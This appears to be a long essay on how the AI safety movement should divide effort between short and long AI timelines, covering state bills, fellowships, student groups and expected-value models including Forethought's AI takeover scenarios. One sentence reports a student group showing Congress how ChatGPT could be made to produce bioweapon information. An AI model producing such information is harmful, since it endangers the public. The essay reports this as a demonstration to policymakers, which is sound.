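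Mild laws may still lead to stronger ones. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI advocacy for the research group Rethink Priorities, looked briefly at past regulation and thought that weak rules had led to strong ones more often than not. The return of audits in Illinois fits that pattern. In June 2026, a federal discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also included sections on transparency, audits and whistleblowers.

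Dickens recommends that advocates write complete bills themselves, because many politicians who would support an AI safety law will never draft one. Specialist lawyers can write most of the text without knowing much about AI, yet few people do this work. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2025) counts only a dozen AI safety bills among the 1,102 AI bills it had tracked in the states that year. Dickens has no policy background and wrote the report in three months, but the state laws and the Senate's failure to agree on basic terms in September 2026 both support this recommendation.

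### Getting people into posts

A trained person can reach a government office in less than a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people who know about technology and pays for them to work in American government offices and think tanks. Applications for its 2026 fellowship closed in August 2025, according to the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Fellows, who didn't need policy experience, trained remotely from January to March, found an office in April or May, and started that summer.

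The institute has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. It claims that every fellow gets a post and that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service. But the institute funds fellows for one or two years, so offices get their work for free, which makes the 100% placement rate less impressive. These figures also count jobs, so they are weak evidence of how much the fellows changed policy.

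Placements can also attract hostile attention. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described Horizon's fellows as a "small army" and noted that some had worked on policies that effective altruists care about. The Fabians' permeation involved similar placements, but effective altruists are making theirs when many Republicans already distrust AI safety. Being open about who pays the fellows would help but wouldn't satisfy every critic.

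The best-known programme for technical researchers is MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs them with mentors. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that, of 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme and another 22% were doing some safety work. Because these fellows had stayed on, they were probably among the more committed.

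The figures for all alumni are higher. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety or security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, suggests that other fellowships probably do worse, especially short or remote ones. MATS (2026) also describes a 2025 survey of alumni, which got 123 responses, but treats the results as an upper limit because successful people were more likely to reply.

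Many of these people might have found similar jobs anyway. MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. When alumni explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research skills and 30 mentioned a stronger CV. So MATS seems to work partly by showing employers that someone is good. If that gets a capable researcher into a job two years sooner, it's worth much more on a short schedule than on a long one.

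Some people who receive this training also end up making AI more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said they worked on capabilities, two of them on training models at Anthropic. The number is small, but the movement had the same problem when it introduced its supporters to AI companies.

### Borrowing other people's decades

Research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. That is about twice as many people as the field employed in 2025, although some may attend more than one fellowship. The review finds a shortage of people who can supervise the graduates, of experienced managers and, on thinner evidence, of people who know how to get things done in politics.

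The judgement and contacts that senior roles need take years or decades to develop. A movement on a short schedule can instead hire people who already have them, such as a lawyer who has spent twenty years around Congress. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reports several interviewees' view that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles within weeks.

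Dickens cites a 2009 book on lobbying that found most factors didn't predict whether a lobbying campaign would succeed. One of the best predictors was how many of the campaign's lobbyists had been policymakers. This is only a correlation, and richer or more popular campaigns may find it easier to hire former officials, but it is another reason to recruit them.

Experienced professionals find the field hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* describes thirteen professionals, with an average of fifteen years' experience, who called it the most complicated career change they had made. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the cause, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, they mostly find committed beginners and experienced people who aren't especially committed. Organisations could bring experienced people in sooner by changing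 how they hire, for instance by accepting a head of operations who is merely sympathetic to the cause.

Movement builders could also seek out talented people instead of waiting for them to apply. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* praises Praxis, an event whose organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them to two days of talks about AI safety. The organisers then helped interested attendees apply for positions. It's too early to know how many will stay in the field, but the method would suit former officials and litigators, whose performance is also on public record.

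The Horizon Institute for Public Service has moved in this direction. Its *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) announces a new senior level, typically for people with at least twelve years' experience, and mentions a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship for professionals who already know government and want to start sooner.

### Is it too late to recruit students?

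University organisers have debated this since at least early 2025. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* argued that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, so recruitment has a deadline. It advised student groups to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. Some people go further and say that if AGI is five years away, student outreach is worthless, though outreach to officials and established researchers still has value.

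Georgia Tech's student group reached a milder version of this conclusion in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. The organisers decided to spend less time teaching new undergraduates and more on assembling strong research teams, partly because of timelines. Their introductory course had also been an inefficient way to find committed people. It had sixteen groups of six to eight students, and the organisers estimated that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members, which is at most about 25 people in a year.

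An organiser at the University of Chicago defended teaching beginners, while estimating that a student with no research experience would need at least three years to reach a good research organisation, even though the group could save them about a year. These students would be too late if AI takes over its own development in 2027, but the organiser thought student groups would have much more leverage if there were five years or more. The organiser admitted to thinking short timelines less likely than most people in that role do, and suspected that this influenced the argument.

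A reader of the *short timelines* post questioned the preference for graduate students, saying that people without much experience had often produced some of the best work in AI safety. If that's right, a few exceptional undergraduates could contribute within two years, but the claim is weak evidence about the average student in an introductory course.

A student who joins a group at the end of 2026 and needs three years to get a research job would start work at the end of 2029. That is about a year before Metaculus's median date for general AI, and some time after the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers. Ord's distribution gives about an 80% chance that transformative AI still won't have arrived two years into the job. So recruiting students is already too late for people who expect AI to take over research in 2027, but it is far from worthless for people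 who share Ord's uncertainty.

Events since 2025 also give a reason not to give up early. The *short timelines* post quoted a forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo that implied a 38% chance that AI could do 99% of remote jobs by the end of 2026. That didn't happen, and a beginner who joined a student group in January 2025 could be ready for a research job by early 2028.

The shortage of supervisors seems to me a better argument against expanding student outreach than short timelines are. If 2,000 fellows are already looking for work and mentors, more beginners won't help much until the field has more senior people. *Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI* suggests that, if targeted recruiting is more efficient, some organisers should leave their groups and recruit directly for AI safety jobs. That makes sense for organisers with a talent for recruiting.

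Letting student groups die would still be a mistake. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that they can easily fall apart without strong organisers, and the *short timelines* post argues that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. Students can also do some useful work quickly. Georgia Tech's group spent about three weeks answering two federal requests for advice on AI policy, and in February 2025 it showed members of Congress how to make ChatGPT produce information about biological weapons.

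### Research, argument, alliances and money

Research institutes look too slow, judging by the Future of Humanity Institute, which took about six years to hire its first technical AI safety researcher. Dickens likewise doubts there is time for a decade or two of policy research before campaigning starts.

California's expert group worked much faster. Senator Wiener's office dates the group's creation to September 2024, and the group published its final report nine months later. The governor had asked for the report, and the members already had established reputations. An institute on a short schedule should probably answer questions that officials are asking now and leave those that need a decade of scholarship to others.

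Books have a similar problem. Bostrom began the project that became *Superintelligence* five years before it came out, so an equally ambitious book begun today might not appear until 2031. Essays and open letters take weeks, but advocates need to choose their message more carefully than they have so far. Dickens shares Landau-Taylor's worry that telling people how important AI is encourages them to build it. He would rather advocates stress that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, which gives an ambitious listener less reason to start another AI company.

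Relations with opponents can produce results quickly if someone with authority brings people together. A critic of SB 1047 had worked on the report behind SB 53, which probably helped SB 53. International relations are harder. Dickens would like someone to push national leaders directly for an AI treaty, but he sees little political will for one and doesn't know how to go about it. For short timelines, the most realistic approach is to use existing contacts, such as those between scientists in the United States and China, because building trust in a new diplomatic network would take years.

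Money is useful right away if someone spends it. Durable funding, such as an endowment that pays for an institute forever, protects the institute from donors' changing interests, but that protection matters little if the next five years are decisive. The movement's current problem is closer to a shortage of people to distribute money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that only a few dozen people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, too few for the field's needs. A few more experienced grantmakers would help, and an endowment wouldn't supply them.

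### Do AI tools shorten the wait?

AI tools can speed up the reading and writing in this work. MATS already uses language models to reject clearly unsuitable applicants and to score the rest against written criteria. A small advocacy group could use AI to compare the three state laws and draft a version for a fourth state in an afternoon, though a lawyer should still check it.

This wouldn't have made much difference in Illinois. Edly-Allen had a bill by early February, and most of the next five months went to committees, negotiations and votes. Applicants to MATS still need one of about 100 mentors. AI can't give a new employee twenty years of contacts in Congress or make a senator trust someone sooner. Most of the steps that slowed the older movements were like these.

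Technical research is the main exception. If AI doubles the speed of safety research, a four-year project takes two years. But companies use the same tools to build better AI, and if that halves the time until the deadline, the safety project gains nothing. METR thinks AI has already helped Anthropic improve its models much faster.

Whether opponents gain as much from AI depends on what was holding each side back. Companies that fought SB 1047 already had plenty of lawyers and lobbyists, so help with drafting probably benefits a group with three employees more than it benefits them. But the companies have stronger models than they release to the public, and can afford to run them for longer. AI also makes it easy for both sides to send officials thousands of plausible letters and analyses. If officials respond by ignoring most of what they receive, they will rely more on people they already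 know, such as a fellow already working in the office, than on well-written briefs.

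## How should effort be divided between short and long timelines?

The AI safety field should give short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because few people work on the problem now and they know roughly what kind of AI they are dealing with. It should still keep a large share of its effort for projects that need more than five years. The exact split depends on guesses that well-informed people disagree about, and existing models are most useful for showing which of these guesses matter.

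### A rule for comparing projects

Leverage is the difference a project makes if a given timeline turns out to be the true one. To find out what a project is worth, multiply its leverage on each timeline by the probability of that timeline, then add up the results:

value = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + p₃ × L₃ + …

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives in the first period, and L₁ is how much good the project does if that happens.

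Suppose a campaigner has to choose between two invented projects. Drafting a bill takes one year and does 10 units of good if transformative AI is more than one year away. Building a movement takes seven years and does 25 units of good if AI is more than seven years away. Neither does any good if it finishes late. The movement is the better choice when

25 × P(over 7 years) > 10 × P(over 1 year)

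which is the same as

P(over 7 years) ÷ P(over 1 year) > 0.4

The campaigner's choice therefore depends on how likely it is that, if transformative AI doesn't arrive within a year, it won't arrive in the following six years either. If that chance is above 40%, the movement is the better choice. The table applies this test to three hypothetical distributions.

| Distribution | P(over 1 year) | P(over 7 years) | Ratio | Value of the bill | Value of the movement |
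|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 8 | 5 |
| Middle | 90% | 45% | 0.50 | 9 | 11.25 |
| Long | 98% | 80% | 0.82 | 9.8 | 20 |

Metaculus's October forecast gives a ratio of very roughly 0.45, so it slightly favours the movement.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 25 units, though. If the movement has only a 50% chance of succeeding even when it has enough time, its expected yield drops to 12.5 units, and the ratio has to exceed 0.8 for the movement to win. The bill then wins easily on the middle distribution, and the movement only just wins on the long one. Nobody knows the success rate of movements. Someone whose deadline falls before transformative AI should also use the probabilities for that deadline, which would favour the bill.

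### Ord's book

In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another. He now thinks this was a mistake. He forecasts about a one in five chance that a new book would come too late, so it would keep 80% of the value it would have if time were no problem.

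Ord then adjusts the comparison because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which gives direct work done today a bonus that a book published in 2031 doesn't get. He thinks this bonus sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. For example, if direct work were worth one and a half times as much now as in five years, the book's 80% would shrink to about 53% by comparison.

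Even so, Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, which can outweigh a fairly large discount. He concludes that people working on transformative AI probably underrate work that needs five or more years.

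Ord's examples are all successes. In 2009, he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Ord had to ask what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and now hundreds of people work in that field. These examples show how much slow projects can achieve, but a fair test would also count the organisations and fields that failed.

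### Is a master's degree worth it?

The invented example has a sharp deadline, but real decisions are more spread out. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen and treat the answer as a distribution. Some of those decisions have probably happened already, and others will come after AI can do most research.

tlevin, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, uses the example of a master's degree in public policy. The student would be away from January 2027 to December 2028 and would then be 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. With a single date for transformative AI, at the end of 2033, the choice is an exact tie. Seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

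The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave tlevin a rough distribution of when the important decisions will be made. To adjust it for leverage, tlevin triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. The last two columns below show the total weight of the years worked before the end of 2036, multiplied by 1.4 for the graduate.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Start work now | Take the degree |
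|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 60 | 63 |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 87 | 60 |

So the degree comes out slightly ahead before the adjustment and far behind after it. The multipliers aren't very reliable. tlevin took them from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they could be totally wrong. But the degree comes out behind even with a multiplier well below three. If only the weight on the years before 2029 changes, the degree falls behind once work in those years is worth more than 1.2 times as much as later work. Anyone who accepts that the problem is at all neglected today will probably accept 1.2.

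Degrees can still be worthwhile, because the student in the example could take a policy job immediately, and someone who can't get one gives up much less by studying. tlevin also points out that a master's degree is fairly flexible. A graduate can still be useful if AI develops unexpectedly, while research written for a particular distant scenario may not be.

### Forethought's three scenarios

The usual argument for concentrating on short timelines is that they are neglected. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, replies that this argument leaves out how good the future would be if people avoided disaster. The note compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

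| Date | Who leads | What the world is like | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Much like today, with little AI outside software and no binding treaties | AI improves very rapidly |
| End of 2035 | Probably the United States, perhaps through a new company or a government project | People have used AI widely for a decade | AI probably improves more slowly |
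| End of 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI is part of everyday life, and AI safety has had twenty more years to prepare | AI probably improves more slowly still |

Taylor and MacAskill divide useful work into two kinds. Work with takeover impact reduces the chance that AI seizes control from humans. Its value is that reduction multiplied by the value of a future without an AI takeover. Work with trajectory impact improves the future if AI doesn't take over, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Its value is that improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover.

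Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by guessing four probabilities for each date and multiplying them. In the table, Taylor's figure comes first.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
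| People reflect well and cooperate | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| Value of the future (1 is the best achievable) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Taylor's estimates imply that the future is worth 29% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines, and MacAskill's imply that it is worth 54% more. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation comes in 2027.

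Taylor's 2035 scenario comes out best. In the 2027 scenario (the first row), Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining an overwhelming lead, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk that a few people end up in control if it gets one. The combined risk is about 24%. By 2035 an American coup is less likely because AI improves more slowly and institutions have had time to prepare. By 2045 China has an even chance of having the lead, which cancels this benefit.

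The advantage of 2035 over 2045 therefore depends heavily on what the Chinese government will be like in twenty years, which nobody can forecast well. The note's figure of 93% for this advantage also seems to be a small mistake. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which gives an advantage of about 75%.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should still focus on shorter timelines, since they can probably reduce the risk by the extra 30% to 50%. They think funders should aim closer to 2035, because it would be hard to start enough organisations and train enough people to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027. With a slower transition, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that humans can still control. People whose work has trajectory impact should focus on 2045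 or so, because takeover is less likely on longer timelines, so more of their work would matter.

The note deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, so a planner has to add those probabilities. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would need to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario to prefer working on it. METR's November findings made the 2027 scenario more likely, which changes the calculation even for someone who accepts every number in the table.

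Forethought calls the exercise rough. Taylor and MacAskill had expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, and changed their minds partly because of China. They say a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have ranked the shortest timelines first. The 29% and 54% figures are therefore too uncertain to base a career choice on. The more robust point is that the better the future would be without a takeover, the more it is worth reducing the risk of one.

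### What ten years of growth are worth

Longer timelines also give a movement time to grow. Forethought's note says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and that it might plausibly continue for ten or twenty years. Over ten years this compounds to a large difference:

1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

A newsletter version of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, traces the range to Benjamin Todd's estimates. He estimated that the number of people grew 10% to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and that committed money grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. Excluding $16.5 billion from FTX, Taylor and MacAskill calculate that the money grew 24% a year. If those figures are six years apart, the rate is closer to 20%, which would mean 6.2-fold growth over a decade.

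AI safety has grown faster, by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, based on the staff counts given earlier. Growth like that usually slows once the people who are easiest to recruit have joined.

Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that the movement could fizzle out, lose its resources or drift away from its values, but think planners can allow for this by assuming a lower growth rate. The reduction may need to be large. If the movement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 35% chance of surviving the decade. If it grows by 10% a year until then, its expected size after a decade is 0.9 times its present size, so spending everything at the start would be slightly better. At 25% annual growth, its expected size is 3.2 times its present size.

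One such collapse came in late 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and over a third of the money in Todd's 2021 total disappeared with it. Losing direction can do just as much damage. If a movement grows 2.6-fold over the decade but half its members have moved on to other goals by the end, only 1.3 times as many people are working on the original goal.

### Delaney's list

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, collects the arguments on both sides. Four of them favour short timelines:

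- **Neglect.** Fewer people will have the chance to work on AI safety if AI comes soon, so each of them contributes more.
- **Predictability.** People can make better plans for AI that resembles today's systems and comes from today's companies.
- **Firefighting.** If the overall risk of catastrophe is fairly low, much of it probably comes from AI arriving unusually early.
- **Option value.** Someone who prepares for short timelines can change plans if AI turns out to be slow, but someone who prepares for long ones may have no time to change.

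Five others favour long timelines:

- **Careers.** Many people in AI safety are junior and will have much more influence in ten years.
- **Serial work.** Some international agreements, and movements that grow exponentially, may only succeed over long periods.
- **Politics.** The Trump administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, and a later one may listen.
- **Playing to your outs.** If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds where humanity has a decent chance may mostly be the ones where AI comes late, so effort should go there.
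- **Flourishing.** The best futures may need more time to prepare for, although China may also have more influence over them.

Firefighting (working on the most urgent danger) and playing to your outs (working on scenarios where success is still possible) suit people with different views of the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI comes early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance that it comes late, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points to the total risk and late arrival contributes 4, so early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests. But if early arrival means a 99% chance of catastrophe, one more researcher will hardly change the odds, and the same person might achieve more by preparing for a later scenario where the outcome is close.

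Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are a bit stronger and suggests focusing on "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which a person thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. This would be some time in 2028 for Metaculus's October forecast and around 2033 for Ord's. Delaney admits this is very simplistic, because in theory people should weigh their impact across every timeline.

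Using the 30th percentile as a single planning date has the same fault as using the single dates that Ord criticises. A campaigner who planned only for 2033 would never start a ten-year project, even if it was several times better than the alternatives. The 30th percentile works better as a rough centre for a mix of shorter and longer projects.

### Can long-timeline work wait?

Delaney's argument about option value leads many people to a simple plan of doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. We can test this plan on the invented campaigner. Suppose the middle distribution gives a 42% chance that AI is more than eight years away and a 30% chance that it is more than twelve.

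Doing the quick project first is clearly better here. If the campaigner spends the first year on the bill and then starts the movement, the movement finishes at the end of year eight. Its expected value falls from 11.25 to 10.5, but the bill keeps its full value of 9, for a total of 19.5. If the campaigner starts with the movement instead, the bill has to wait until year eight, when it is worth only 4.2, and the total is about 15.5.

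If another urgent project always appears, people who plan to do the slow work next may never begin it. AI safety has had a new urgent project in most recent years, with a summit to influence, a state bill to defend and then a break-in to respond to. Delay also lowers the value of the slow work. After five years of delay, the movement would need twelve years in total, and its expected value would be 7.5, a third less than at the start.

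The plan also works much better for some kinds of long-timeline work than for others. Research on how to control the AI systems of 2045 can wait, since nobody knows what they will look like. But training the people who will supervise other researchers in 2036 has to start before 2034, because its steps have to happen in order. Delaney makes an exception for this sort of work, saying that people can't rush community-building at the end.

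Work aimed at short timelines can also help prepare for long ones. Forethought notes that it builds a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. A junior researcher who spends 2027 on an urgent project will have nine years of experience by 2036. This is a reason to include junior people in urgent projects, even if experienced researchers alone would finish slightly sooner.

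### Earlier models of timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord considered when to do slow work. He argued that because the distant future is hard to foresee, research done decades early may address the wrong problem and could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But choosing a good direction, gaining skills and recruiting people are worth more when done early. He thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that a movement that grew too fast might collapse or change its values. He was least sure how early to start serial work, whose steps must be done in order, and noted that examples from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

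Ord therefore recommended about a decade of growth and planning, followed by a greater focus on direct research. At the time, surveys put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050. The decade Ord recommended for growth and planning is now over, and most forecasts now give earlier dates for human-level AI, so the same argument supports more direct work today than it did in 2014.

A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned some of these ideas into equations. He compared work for AI that comes "soon", within twenty years, with work for AI that comes "later", twenty to seventy years away. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Each doubling then adds the same amount, so an extra researcher helps most where few others will ever work. In his first model, the value of soon work relative to later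 work is the product of three ratios:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

In one estimate, AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later. Work on the earlier scenario was 1.5 times as well targeted, because people can see nearby problems more clearly. The later scenario would receive ten times as many resources in total, so extra work on it would achieve less. Multiplying these three ratios makes extra work on the earlier scenario about three times as valuable.

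The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the solution is needed. The total resources then drop out, and what matters is how much work people have already done on each problem:

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work aimed at AI arriving later was then worth about 1.5 times as much as work aimed at AI arriving soon. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie in between, and tentatively concluded that the field was neglecting the possibility that AI would come soon.

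The inputs were medians of five to eight guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the guesses varied widely. The first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and 153 with all the highest. But the first ratio has clearly changed since then. If the other numbers stayed the same, even the growth model would favour work aimed at short timelines once AI was more than a third as likely to come soon as later, and many forecasters now think it is more likely to come soon.

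Other models estimate how fast a funder should spend. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends that funders invest all their money while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, and spend about 3% of it a year once the median date for AGI is within a few decades. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) reaches much higher figures. It models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and divides it between research and influence over AI developers, with the rest earning interest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The table gives the share of capital that the funder should have spent each year between 2022 and 2030.

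| How hard success is | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3% a year. Metaculus's median is now 2030, so the first column is the relevant one. A funder that spent 35% of its remaining money each year would have 18% of the original amount left after four years, ignoring investment returns.

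The timeline matters most when success is hard. A funder should then save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, unless time is too short and it has to spend what it has. In the model, saving for long timelines is only occasionally the best choice when AI will probably come soon. Higher spending is best if research is highly serial, but also if it is easy to divide among many people. Cook and Corlouer couldn't yet fully explain the serial result.

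They also assumed that influence over AI developers fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years, as companies rise and fall and other groups start competing for developers' attention. At that rate, only 8% of the influence a movement gains in 2026 would remain in 2036. The model also includes diminishing returns, with doubled research spending making research only 1.23 times as fast. A movement that became 9.3 times as rich in ten years would therefore progress almost twice as fast.

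The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* has about forty inputs, and Cook says some of them got no more than five minutes' thought. It mostly leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay, and assumes that spending can't delay AI. One reader noticed that spending in the model peaked after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this counted against the whole model. Such a late peak may be reasonable while the movement's money is growing quickly, but it is an odd plan for anyone who thinks outsiders will lose their influence early.

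In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) found that wrongly planning for medium timelines does more harm than wrongly planning for short ones. When a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines became nearly certain of short ones, changing the spending plan to match improved the result by 40%, compared with 20% for the opposite change. If Cook's inputs are roughly right, a funder who can't decide between the two should lean towards spending sooner.

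### One person's choice and the movement's

The rule at the start of this section selects only one option, which is fine for one person but bad for a whole movement, where the first person to draft a bill achieves far more than the hundredth. If a thousand campaigners shared the middle distribution and each applied the rule alone, all of them would build the movement and nobody would draft the bill.

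Cotton-Barratt assumes that each project's benefit grows with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. If so, and if the projects don't affect each other, the best split of effort is in proportion to the projects' expected values.

| Distribution | Effort on the bill | Effort on the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 62% | 38% |
| Middle | 44% | 56% |
| Long | 33% | 67% |

Even someone with the short distribution, which favors the bill over the movement by 8 to 5, should want more than a third of the effort to go to the movement. Real returns won't be exactly logarithmic, but any plan in which each extra person helps less than the last will spread effort similarly.

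One person adds very little to the total effort on either short or long timelines, so their choice should depend on which projects are short of people and what they are good at. Delaney thinks staff at AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree about the forecast. A sixteen-year-old can do very little about AI in 2027 but could be running an organisation by 2045. A person shouldn't drop a promising ten-year project just because the movement as a whole needs to act faster, and a funder shouldn't choose every grant to fit the same timeline.

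The movement can't tell which projects are short of people without knowing how it now divides its effort between short and long timelines. Nobody seems to have measured this, though Delaney suggests analyzing it. Ord has the impression that people call for short-timeline work much more often than long-timeline work, and worries that the field has gone beyond hedging and is betting on AI coming early, but says it is hard to know the full range of work. tlevin suspects that the present split may be about right. The staff counts don't settle the disagreement because they group people by subject, and a policy researcher could be preparing for AI to arrive in either 2027 or 2045.

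The closest thing to data is Cook and Corlouer's estimate that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year in 2022, which is how funders with plenty of time would behave. That estimate is four years old and covers only money. A survey could ask organisations when they expect each current project to start being useful, which would show how much of the field's work can't have a useful effect before 2031.
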